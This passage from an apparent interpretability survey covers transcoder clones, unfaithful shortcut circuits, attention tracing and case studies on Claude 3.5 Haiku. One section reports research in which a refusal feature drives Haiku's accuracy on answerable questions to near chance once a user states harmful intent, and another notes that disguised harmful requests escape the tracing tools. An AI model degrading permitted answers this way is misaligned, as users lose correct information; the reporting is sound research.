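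The consistency scores matter more for testing graphs. On a scale where 1 means a feature shifts the logits along the same line in every context, the features Duan expected to be cleanest averaged 0.61 in GPT-2 small, but only 0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 in Gemma 2 2B. These were not transcoder features, and most tests used a single strength. Still, the low scores suggest that in the larger models, a feature's effect on one prompt gives little indication of its effect on another.

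## How a clone can match the outputs by a different route

A transcoder is trained to match the MLP layer's output with few active features, and neither goal depends on how the original computes that output. If several mechanisms fit the training text equally well, the sparsity penalty favours the one with the fewest active features, even if the original works differently. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT with no error on its training text might still have learned a different function from the original's, and so make large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

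In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) traces the problem to the switch from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what a model's activations contain, and any readable description that reproduces them is valid. A transcoder also implies how one state leads to the next, and it can be wrong about that even when its outputs are right. Olah expects the problem to be limited because transcoders have to match the original after every layer. If two sorting programs had identical memory after every step, they would probably be running the same algorithm.

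This safeguard is weaker for a CLT. Its features can write to a late layer without reading the outputs of the layers in between, so it can match every intermediate state without using any of them.

### Two steps collapsed into one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small network that the researchers built by hand. It has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer has four neurons:

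*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)  *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)  *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, then *e* is 1 and *f* is 0. If *a* and *b* are equal, both neurons are 0. The second layer has one neuron, *i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained PLTs and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The PLT for the second layer read *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, as the real neuron does. The CLT had no active features in the second layer. Instead, its first layer worked as a lookup table. Four features each detected one of the four inputs with a true answer and wrote both the intermediate values and the final result. Four more features handled inputs where at least one pair matched.

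On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), *e*, *g* and *i* are active in the original, so a CLT that copied these steps would need three active features, while the lookup table needs one. A graph drawn from the lookup-table CLT would show no step between the inputs and the answer. But if we set *e* to 0 between the layers of the original, *i* also drops to 0, whereas the same change in the CLT has no effect on *i*.

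### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

Under the tanh penalty with *c* = 4, a feature with an activation of 1 that writes a vector of length 1 to one layer has a penalty of tanh(4), or 0.9993. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a second layer, the joint length of its decoder vectors rises to √2 and the penalty rises to 0.99998. Using a separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.9993. An active early feature can therefore produce output that later features would otherwise produce, with almost no added penalty. A TopK CLT counts only active features, so the extra output adds no penalty at all.

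A lookup table usually needs many more features than a step-by-step computation, which should limit how much a CLT can replace computation with lookup. The hand-built network had only 16 inputs to memorise. The researchers concede that such tables may be infeasible for a language model, which has vastly more possible inputs.

### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case in their graphs for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The PLTs' graph had a long chain of Copenhagen features. It also had Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. None of this appears in the CLT's graph. They write that the CLT is unfaithful here if the original model also works this way.

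Researchers designed CLTs to merge repeated Copenhagen features. But going from Copenhagen to Denmark changes the concept, so a CLT that loses this change may omit a real step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* proposes telling these cases apart in the original model by stopping the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote. The behaviour should survive if both layers only add to the same feature, and break if the later layer turns one feature into another.

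The researchers also looked for signs that CLTs shift work to early layers. In GPT-2 small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's direct contribution to the chosen token came from features in the first two layers. With PLTs, contributions built up steadily from layer to layer.

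The Gemma result is weaker evidence than it looks. A CLT feature counts towards the layer it reads from, even if it writes mostly to later layers, so a CLT that merged only harmless repetition would show some of the same pattern. The CLT and the PLTs also came from different research groups, so other training differences could have contributed.

Their most detailed case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The PLT graph has two groups of late features, one that promotes any form of "sell" and one that promotes present-tense verbs in general. The CLT graph has a feature for forms of "sell" but no counterpart to the verb group, and its features connect mostly to very early ones that respond to particular tokens. The PLT graph therefore suggests that general grammar helps to produce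 the memorised word, while the CLT graph suggests that the model only recalls it.

The verb features seem to be general. They fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering them against their usual direction changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. These results favour the PLTs' account, but the researchers point out that nobody knows the true mechanism. The CLT could be accurate for this prompt, and the intermediate step could be an artefact of the PLTs.

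### Objections to the argument

One commenter asked whether the lost step matters, since a single layer can compute the hand-built network's function. Lange, who trained the CLTs, replied that the original network takes two steps and that a CLT is supposed to show how the original solved the task. The same commenter thought the licence case might only show that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange answered that the penalty makes CLTs more likely to miss features of this kind, and that further case studies were under way.

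Another commenter suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1, and argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange liked the test but thought faithfulness required more than correct predictions. For example, two models could give the same product for every pair of numbers even if one used repeated addition and the other used the method taught in school.

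Two methods that always give the same answer are interchangeable for someone who only needs to predict what the model will answer. But someone who wants to change the model, or check whether it performed an intermediate calculation, needs to know which method the model actually uses.

### Memorising what the original computes

Per-layer transcoders can take shortcuts too, as Olah's toy model shows. The original is a one-layer network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number:

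|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

A transcoder trained on random lists recovered these units almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a "datapoint feature" that fires on *p* and writes *p*, so one active feature could replace three. The original model has no such unit and treats *p* like any other list.

The difference shows when the input changes slightly. Suppose the datapoint feature's activation is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2, or zero if that sum is negative, and the feature writes its activation to each of the first three places. On *p*, its activation is 1 and its output is correct. If *x*₁ falls to 0.5, the original returns (0.5, 1, 1) in those places, but the feature returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

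In Olah's tests, which he describes as very preliminary, how strongly datapoint features formed depended on the product of how often the list was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was. Web text contains many exact repeats, such as software licences. The original model may also memorise some of these passages, in which case a feature for the whole passage would be faithful. We can't tell from the feature alone whether the original model or the transcoder did the memorising.

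### Checking against a known mechanism

Researchers rarely know a language model's true mechanism, but they partly understand one in GPT-2 small. The model tends to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this to a set of neurons that together make earlier years less likely and later years more likely.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes how a CLT with about 590,000 features represented the same task. The CLT's token accuracy was 59%, and many of its features were both readable and relevant. However, the feature with the strongest effect on "18" promoted years above 60 largely regardless of the starting year, so it promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature contributed only if the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and a third only if it was 1711. Goodfire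 notes that the narrowest features look more like special-case lookups than the original neurons do.

This fits the idea that sparsity encourages lookup tables, but the way Goodfire chose the features could also explain it. Goodfire took them from the graph for a single prompt, with 1711 as the starting year, whereas the 2023 study combined results from many prompts. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect on the logits separately, which leaves out how features work together.

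### Agreement on familiar inputs

The hand-built network shows how little a perfect match can establish. Mao and colleagues cited 98.7% agreement to rule out a poor clone. Their test could have exposed a clone that often gave the wrong token, but it could not detect one that got the right token by a shortcut. Testing on a new kind of input is more demanding, because two mechanisms that agree on familiar cases may give different outputs there.

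Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran such tests before transcoders came into use. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, then simplified the vectors that the second layer uses to compute its attention pattern. Reducing these vectors from 32 dimensions to four left nearly all predictions unchanged on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the simplified model often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. The simplified vectors seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the original needed for new arrangements.

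A different simplification had the opposite effect. Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to the position with the highest attention weight, and the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. Someone studying it would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

They found a similar gap in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but showed no clear gap on more deeply nested Java. For words that had appeared earlier in a function, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. These models were small, and the simplifications affected attention instead of replacing MLP layers, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the gap would be for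 a transcoder clone. But the risk is similar, because researchers also fit transcoders to a particular collection of text.

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Two models can also agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the input. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured this across eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They asked each model yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities for the two answers. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed.

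The squared correlation between two models' values is 1 if one model's values perfectly predict the other's on a straight line and 0 if the two are unrelated. Across the pairs of models, the median was 0.718 for the log-odds, 0.451 for the changes caused by removing sentences, and 0.168 for the changes caused by removing single words.

Part of this gap arises because both models often answer correctly. Suppose two models' log-odds for yes average 3 when the correct answer is yes and −3 when it is no, with equal numbers of each, and vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the models' log-odds is then 0.9, and its square is 0.81, even though they are related only through the correct answer. Measuring how much each model's log-odds change when a sentence is removed cancels this effect, because it compares each model with itself on the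 same question.

Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by separating the questions by correct answer:

| Questions included | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on effects of removing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

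The gap mostly disappears within one answer and reverses when both models are right. An earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for transferring an explanation from one model to another. The last two rows cast doubt on "necessary", at least for fine differences in confidence. The models' disagreement about which sentences matter is more than measurement noise, because repeated measurements suggested that perfect agreement would have scored at least 0.913.

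None of these models was a clone of another. A clone would probably do better, because it learns to match its original layer by layer. The study is more relevant to using an open model to explain a closed one, which worked well in some cases. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, the sentence that most influenced Qwen was also the most influential for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. On the remaining questions, the two models matched 47% of the time.

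### Training for faithfulness

One proposed remedy for CLTs adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of measuring their joint length, so that each extra output is penalized more. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers, probably because of the tanh function in the penalty. Two vectors of length 1 now count as 2 instead of √2, but the penalty was already almost at its maximum of 1, so the change matters only for features that write very little. Applying tanh to each layer separately would penalize a second output as much as a second feature, but it would also make the CLT less likely to merge real repetition.

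Another proposal is to let features write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. The limit would prevent shortcuts across many layers, but not the one in the hand-built network, which spans only two adjacent layers.

Olah instead tried matching the Jacobian, which records how each output changes when each input changes slightly. Training adds the penalty

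‖*J*(MLP) − *J*(TC)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. In the example above, the datapoint feature gives the right output on *p* but the wrong Jacobian. Changing *x*₁ should affect only the first output, but it affects all three. Calculating the full matrices would be very expensive, so Olah estimated the penalty by comparing how the two networks respond to changes in random directions.

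This removed the datapoint feature, although some of the remaining features were slightly distorted. A transcoder could still match the Jacobian without copying the original's computation, by adding features that are barely active but have large weights. These change the Jacobian but add little to a penalty on activity. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If the original is in superposition, its Jacobian includes small accidental effects that a good explanation should leave out. Existing transcoders do have room to improve. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in late layers of Gemma 3, transcoders match the Jacobian less well than a sparse selection of the original's neurons does.

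Training on the original's final outputs might seem a more direct solution, but the transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained this way overfitted, as described earlier. They trained PLTs in two set-ups, reading either the original's residual stream or the clone's, then tested each version in both and measured how far the prediction loss rose above the original's:

| What they trained | Tested on the original's residual stream | Tested on the clone's residual stream |
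|---|---|---|
| PLTs reading the original's stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| PLTs reading the clone's stream | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Pieces of the original's weights | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

These transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, and failed when the errors changed. CLTs showed the same pattern. A transcoder that had learned what its MLP layer does would perform about equally well in both set-ups. PLTs trained one layer at a time did better, with a rise of 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place.

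The last row of the table covers the method that splits the original's weight matrices into simple pieces. The method keeps the original's nonlinear functions, and training repeatedly switches off combinations of pieces that should not matter for the current token, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. These two features probably explain why it performs steadily in both set-ups. But its robustness is limited, since the KL divergence from the original rose from 0.83 to 25 when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging combinations for 160 steps instead of 20.

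## What the trace leaves out

Even if a clone copied the original model's steps exactly, its attribution graphs would omit parts of the explanation. Researchers freeze the attention patterns and draw only the active features, so a graph can't show why the model attended to particular tokens or which features were inactive. Transcoder errors and imprecise labels leave further gaps. Error nodes mark some of these gaps, but most of the others are unmarked, so a graph can look complete even when it omits the step that determined the answer.

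### Why attention went to a particular word

One prompt opens with the writer's love of visiting Aunt Sally and breaks off at "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". In Ameisen and colleagues' graph of this answer, direct edges run from features on the first "Sally" to features that promote the word and to its logit. The graph therefore shows that the model repeated a name from earlier in the prompt, but not why attention carried information forward from that word rather than from "visiting" or "sad".

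Researchers already knew roughly how models handle such cases. Many models have attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, a behaviour known as induction. Earlier methods had revealed this in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as "a kind of regression".

The trace leaves out more of the work when the question is multiple-choice. When asked in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers B. The graph traces the answer to a feature on the tokens after the letter B in the question, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seemed to fire on correct options, and interventions showed that these were crucial to the answer. They had to find them by hand because the features act by directing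 attention.

### Tracing attention through queries and keys

An attention head computes a query vector at the position that receives information and a key vector at each position it could draw on. The dot product of the query and a key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores for all positions into weights that add up to 1. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain these scores in terms of features. Suppose the receiving position has features with activations *a*ᵢ and directions *u*ᵢ, and the other position has features with activations *b*ⱼ and directions *v*ⱼ. Leaving out constants and reconstruction error,

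score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ (*u*ᵢ · *Wv*ⱼ)

where the matrix *W* combines the head's query and key parameters. Each term is the contribution of one query feature paired with one key feature, and a negative term makes the head attend less. With 100 active features at each position, one score is the sum of 10,000 such terms, so researchers rank the pairs and read the largest.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge of the graph. Information can take many routes between two distant layers. With five layers in between and ten heads in each, it can pass through any one head or bypass them all at each layer, which gives 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by building their graphs from SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then spans a single layer, so they can calculate how much each head contributed to it. But SAEs don't replace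 the MLP layers, so the edges through those layers are no longer exactly linear and may be specific to the prompt.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, researchers found two steps. When the model processes the first "Sally", features for first names act as queries and match key features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". This match carries over the information that the preceding word was "Aunt", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle then activate on "Sally". At the second "Aunt", a small set of heads has queries that match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular, so it attends to "Sally".

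To test this, Kamath and colleagues turned down the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only where certain heads used them as keys. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads for this effect. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many, probably because the other heads would otherwise have compensated.

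The same method partly explained how the model answered a multiple-choice question. The attention heads that carried the letter B forward attended to features for correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's choice. But when Kamath and colleagues tried to find out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

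Knowing which heads carried an edge can matter as much as knowing which features it connects. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". In both graphs, the features that led to the answer received much of their input from "banana" features, and these inputs didn't show why the answers were opposite. The difference was in which heads carried the inputs. One group attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another group did when it didn't match. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

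These methods explain a head's scores, but the pattern also depends on how the scores at different positions compare. Scores of 3 and 1 give weights of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 5 and 3. A pair of features that adds 2 to every score therefore has no effect on the pattern, however large its contribution to the scores looks. To explain why a head attended to one word, researchers may also have to explain why it ignored the others, and they still have to find those reasons by hand.

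### How a stated harmful purpose changes an answer

In November 2025, Anthropic used these methods to study a behaviour that researchers would have missed with frozen attention patterns. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

With the harmful context, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases, which is evidence against the context having changed what the model represented as true. The heads often attended to the wrong option, which is evidence against a later layer having switched the answer after the heads selected the right one.

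The researchers traced the interference to a single refusal feature, which normally fires when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the heads that select an answer, this feature, as a query, interacts negatively with key features that detect harm. For one such pair, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature's interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible. It thus seems to steer attention away from text that looks harmful, which in these questions often includes the correct answer.

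Steering against the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Changing the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result. This second test leaves the feature's other effects alone, so the recovery must have come through attention.

Accuracy dropped to 48.1%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two options. This fits the researchers' finding that the two options received similar attention. A model that always identified the right option and deliberately avoided it would score 0%. The average can't rule out that the model did this on some questions and answered others normally.

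Other interventions gave mixed results. If attention avoids the correct option because it looks harmful, suppressing the harm-detection feature on that option should restore the correct answer, but it didn't do so consistently. Making the wrong option look more harmful worked better, raising accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that several features may detect harm, so suppressing one isn't enough. They also found that unexplained error interacted with the refusal feature in ways they hadn't fully characterised.

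In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads across a wide range of text and found that the heads involved here use the same selection mechanism far beyond multiple-choice questions. They warn that what a head does in one narrow task rarely matches its behaviour overall. The refusal feature may therefore affect other kinds of answers in the same way. Anthropic found an early sign of this in prompts where users list medical symptoms. A feature for such lists also interacts negatively with the refusal feature, and the model tends not to attend to the symptoms.

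### Replacing the attention layers too

A more ambitious remedy is to replace attention with readable parts, as transcoders replace the MLP layers. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes an attempt at Anthropic to train a layer with many simple heads to imitate one of the original model's attention layers. Some of the new heads were interpretable, including a few that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers blamed the training set-up and concluded that the approach could probably work but wouldn't be easy.

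The researchers made more progress with multi-token transcoders, whose features can carry information from one position to another. Each feature uses a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, so it can show what information moves and where, but not why. When the researchers limited each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that attention features are often spread over several heads, so explaining heads one at a time may be misleading.

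Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention, replaces the attention patterns as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace all the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer model. This produced a clear graph of induction, but the model was too limited to show much else. Many of Lorsa's parameters also died in training. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) traces this partly to random starting values. Attention outputs vary mostly within a lower-dimensional subspace, and starting the Lorsa heads within that subspace sharply reduced the number of dead parameters.

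Researchers can now use this kind of clone on a larger model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents "complete replacement models" from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, with support for graphs of Qwen3-1.7B. In these graphs, each attention unit is a separate node, and selecting one shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention.

*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) uses three types of transcoder on GPT-2. One reproduces the attention patterns, another the information that attention carries, and the third the MLP outputs. The first has separate features for queries and keys, and is trained to match the pattern of every head in a layer. Typically 10 to 20 of its features are active per token, with more in the later layers.

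Every extra replacement adds its own errors. Kamath and colleagues tried building graphs with multi-token transcoders, and with SAEs on the attention outputs, before they settled on the residual stream. In both cases, errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs, which then explained less of the computation outside attention.

Another option is to retrain the original model so that its attention is simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that after GPT-2 was post-trained for sparse attention, explaining the edges of a graph required 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. The explanation then applies to the retrained model, which may not work in quite the same way as the original.

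### When error nodes block the trace

In one example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a harmful request disguised by scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. The graph contained refusal features at the point where the answer began, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Since error nodes have no inputs, the researchers couldn't find out what in the request had triggered the refusal.

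The transcoders were trained on ordinary text, so they were likely to do badly on a prompt that didn't resemble it. This matters for safety research because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look unlike ordinary text. A clone that explains routine answers well may therefore fail on the answers that safety researchers most need to understand.

Error nodes also account for a large share of the influence on more ordinary prompts. Even with the best CLT that Zhuo and colleagues compared on Qwen3-8B-Base, nearly two-fifths of the influence on the answer started at error nodes on average. Researchers can still learn something from such a graph, because its features may form a recognisable path that they can test. Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms in all their main examples despite the error nodes.

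### Features that stayed silent

A feature with an activation of zero has no effect on later features, so researchers leave it out of the graph. But whatever kept the feature inactive may have decided the answer. Suppose a feature that makes the model decline to answer has a threshold of 1. The question contributes 2 to its input, and a familiar name contributes −1.5. The total is 0.5, so the feature doesn't fire and the model answers. Without the name, the feature would have fired at 2. The graph omits both the feature and the negative contribution that kept it inactive.

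Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied why Haiku answers some questions and says it can't answer others, since features for known names suppress its "can't answer" features. To find the missing features, they compared pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented Michael Batkin. A feature that fires for Batkin but not for Jordan is a good candidate for one that the familiar name suppresses. The researchers can add it to the Jordan graph despite its zero activation and trace what pushed its input below the threshold.

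The comparison works only if someone already has an idea of what might be missing, because the two prompts have to differ in the right respect. A graph of active features, by contrast, can reveal a mechanism that nobody expected. Checking every inactive feature isn't practical, since nearly all of the clone's millions of features are inactive on any given token.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. This could work without a second prompt, but it would miss features with more than one source of suppression. Suppose a second source in the example above also contributes −1.5. The input is then −1, and removing either source raises it only to 0.5, still below the threshold.

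### When the label is broader than the feature

Researchers interpret a graph using the labels on its features, but these are usually too coarse to predict exactly when a feature fires. A label can also cover cases where the feature doesn't fire. If a CLT has separate features for New York and Los Angeles, its feature for American cities may stop firing on those two. Researchers call this feature absorption. A reader who relies on the label "American cities" would expect the feature in a graph about New York, and might conclude from its absence that the model hadn't treated New York as a city.

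Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled addition features from passages of text, including the one with the feature for 6 and 9. They also had trouble distinguishing features that respond to a broad range of numbers from those that respond to a narrow range, and some features looked specialised only because certain numbers were common in the text. They found these mistakes by checking the features against every sum. Outside arithmetic, nobody can list all the inputs, so similar mistakes with features for, say, different kinds of refusal would be much harder to notice.

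Paulo and Belrose tested written descriptions more strictly in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (January 2025). They replaced an MLP layer with a transcoder, then had a language model predict each feature's activation from its description and the surrounding text. When they ran the original model with these predicted activations, its performance suffered about as much as when they set the transcoder's output to zero. The descriptions were therefore too imprecise to replace the features.

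Replacing a feature with predictions based on its description is a much harder test of the description than using it to recognise passages on which the feature fires. Suppose a transcoder has 30,000 features, of which 50 should be active. If the predictions wrongly activate just 1% of the others, about 300 extra features write to the residual stream and swamp the right ones. So a description that helps a person follow a graph can still be useless as a substitute for the feature.

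Many descriptions also cover only when a unit fires, not what it does next. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The same could happen with a transcoder feature if researchers label it only from the passages that activate it.

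Features also come at a fixed level of detail, while the useful level depends on the question. Researchers have proposed "Matryoshka" SAEs, in which broad and narrow features can coexist. These might reduce the need to group features by hand, but someone would still have to describe each feature accurately.

### From one prompt to every prompt

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Someone who wants to know how a model generally handles a task would prefer to read the clone's connections that stay the same for every prompt, but these can be hard to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues looked up the strongest such connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

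Interference between features that share the residual stream creates accidental connections between them. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude. But among 10 million random directions, about 16,000 would have a similarity to a given direction above 0.1 or below −0.1. Some of the resulting connections may be stronger than the ones the model uses. A connection does no harm if its two features never fire together, and it then doesn't appear in a graph of a single prompt, where only active features matter. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding such connections was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

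Researchers reproduced the problem of accidental connections in a small network that had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. They trained two copies from different random starting points. The connections the task required were clearly positive in both copies, but the accidental ones in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, the two kinds overlapped in strength, so discarding all the weak connections would have removed some useful ones.

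Weighting each connection by how often its two features fire together removes many of the accidental connections. But it can also give a high rank to pairs of features that often fire together and have almost no direct connection. It also misses suppression, because if one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together and their weighted connection is zero. Suppressed features that are missing from the graph of a single prompt are therefore also missing from the general account of how features connect.

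In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson measured interference in an actual language model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Using a transcoder for its MLP layer, they calculated the roughly 331 million fixed connections between the model's tokens, positions, features and logits.

In one example, the model has to predict the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because other contributions outweigh it. None of the model's three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path ranks "Mrs" highest, attention ranks "ely" highest and the MLP layer ranks "ATION" highest, but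 "E" scores fairly well on all three. Someone who read only the top connection on each path would therefore miss the right answer on all of them.

Turner and colleagues estimated how much each connection affects the output probabilities, to separate useful connections from accidental ones. For a sample of connections, they also measured whether removing each one made the predictions better or worse. The connections with the largest estimated effects were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the range. A connection's size was a much poorer guide to whether it was helpful. The largest connections were helpful for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but for one that responds to French word endings, they promoted Arabic script.

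Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the prediction loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues cut the connections to roughly the number of original parameters, performance got much worse. In their sample, almost half the connections were helpful on average, so a better way of detecting interference would not make the model simple enough to read. They suspect that the features themselves are the obstacle and that other units, perhaps ones that group tokens by language or part of speech, would need far fewer connections.

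Fixed connections are easier to read when researchers restrict them to a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition, keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the connections then made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The result describes addition in general, not only 36 + 59, but it covers only direct connections through the residual stream and leaves out what attention carries from one number to the other.

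## What traced answers have shown about language models

Most of what researchers have learned from clones comes from one set of case studies, published by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used the method described so far to trace answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku and tested the traces in Haiku itself. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

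An intervention can confirm a mechanism on a given prompt regardless of how the researchers chose that prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring any effects. But we can't infer from these selected cases how often Haiku uses such mechanisms, because the prompts that gave no insight may involve very different ones. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and expect the sample to be biased towards whatever their tools capture well.

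### Intermediate steps

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer. On the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The shorter one runs directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features and looks like a memorised association.

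Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital" instead, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. For the swap from Texas to California described earlier, they took the "California" features from a graph of the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Some swaps with places that aren't US states needed stronger changes. The experiments are good evidence that Haiku uses the Texas step, but they don't measure how much the direct route contributes to the normal answer.

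A medical example has the same structure. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named it. Features for bile duct and gallbladder disorders were also active, and when the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku suggested decreased appetite, which fits those disorders. A prompt about possible heart failure gave a less clear result. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, a good way to tell heart failure from a blocked artery, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether it had compared the two.

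### Rhymes chosen in advance

Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

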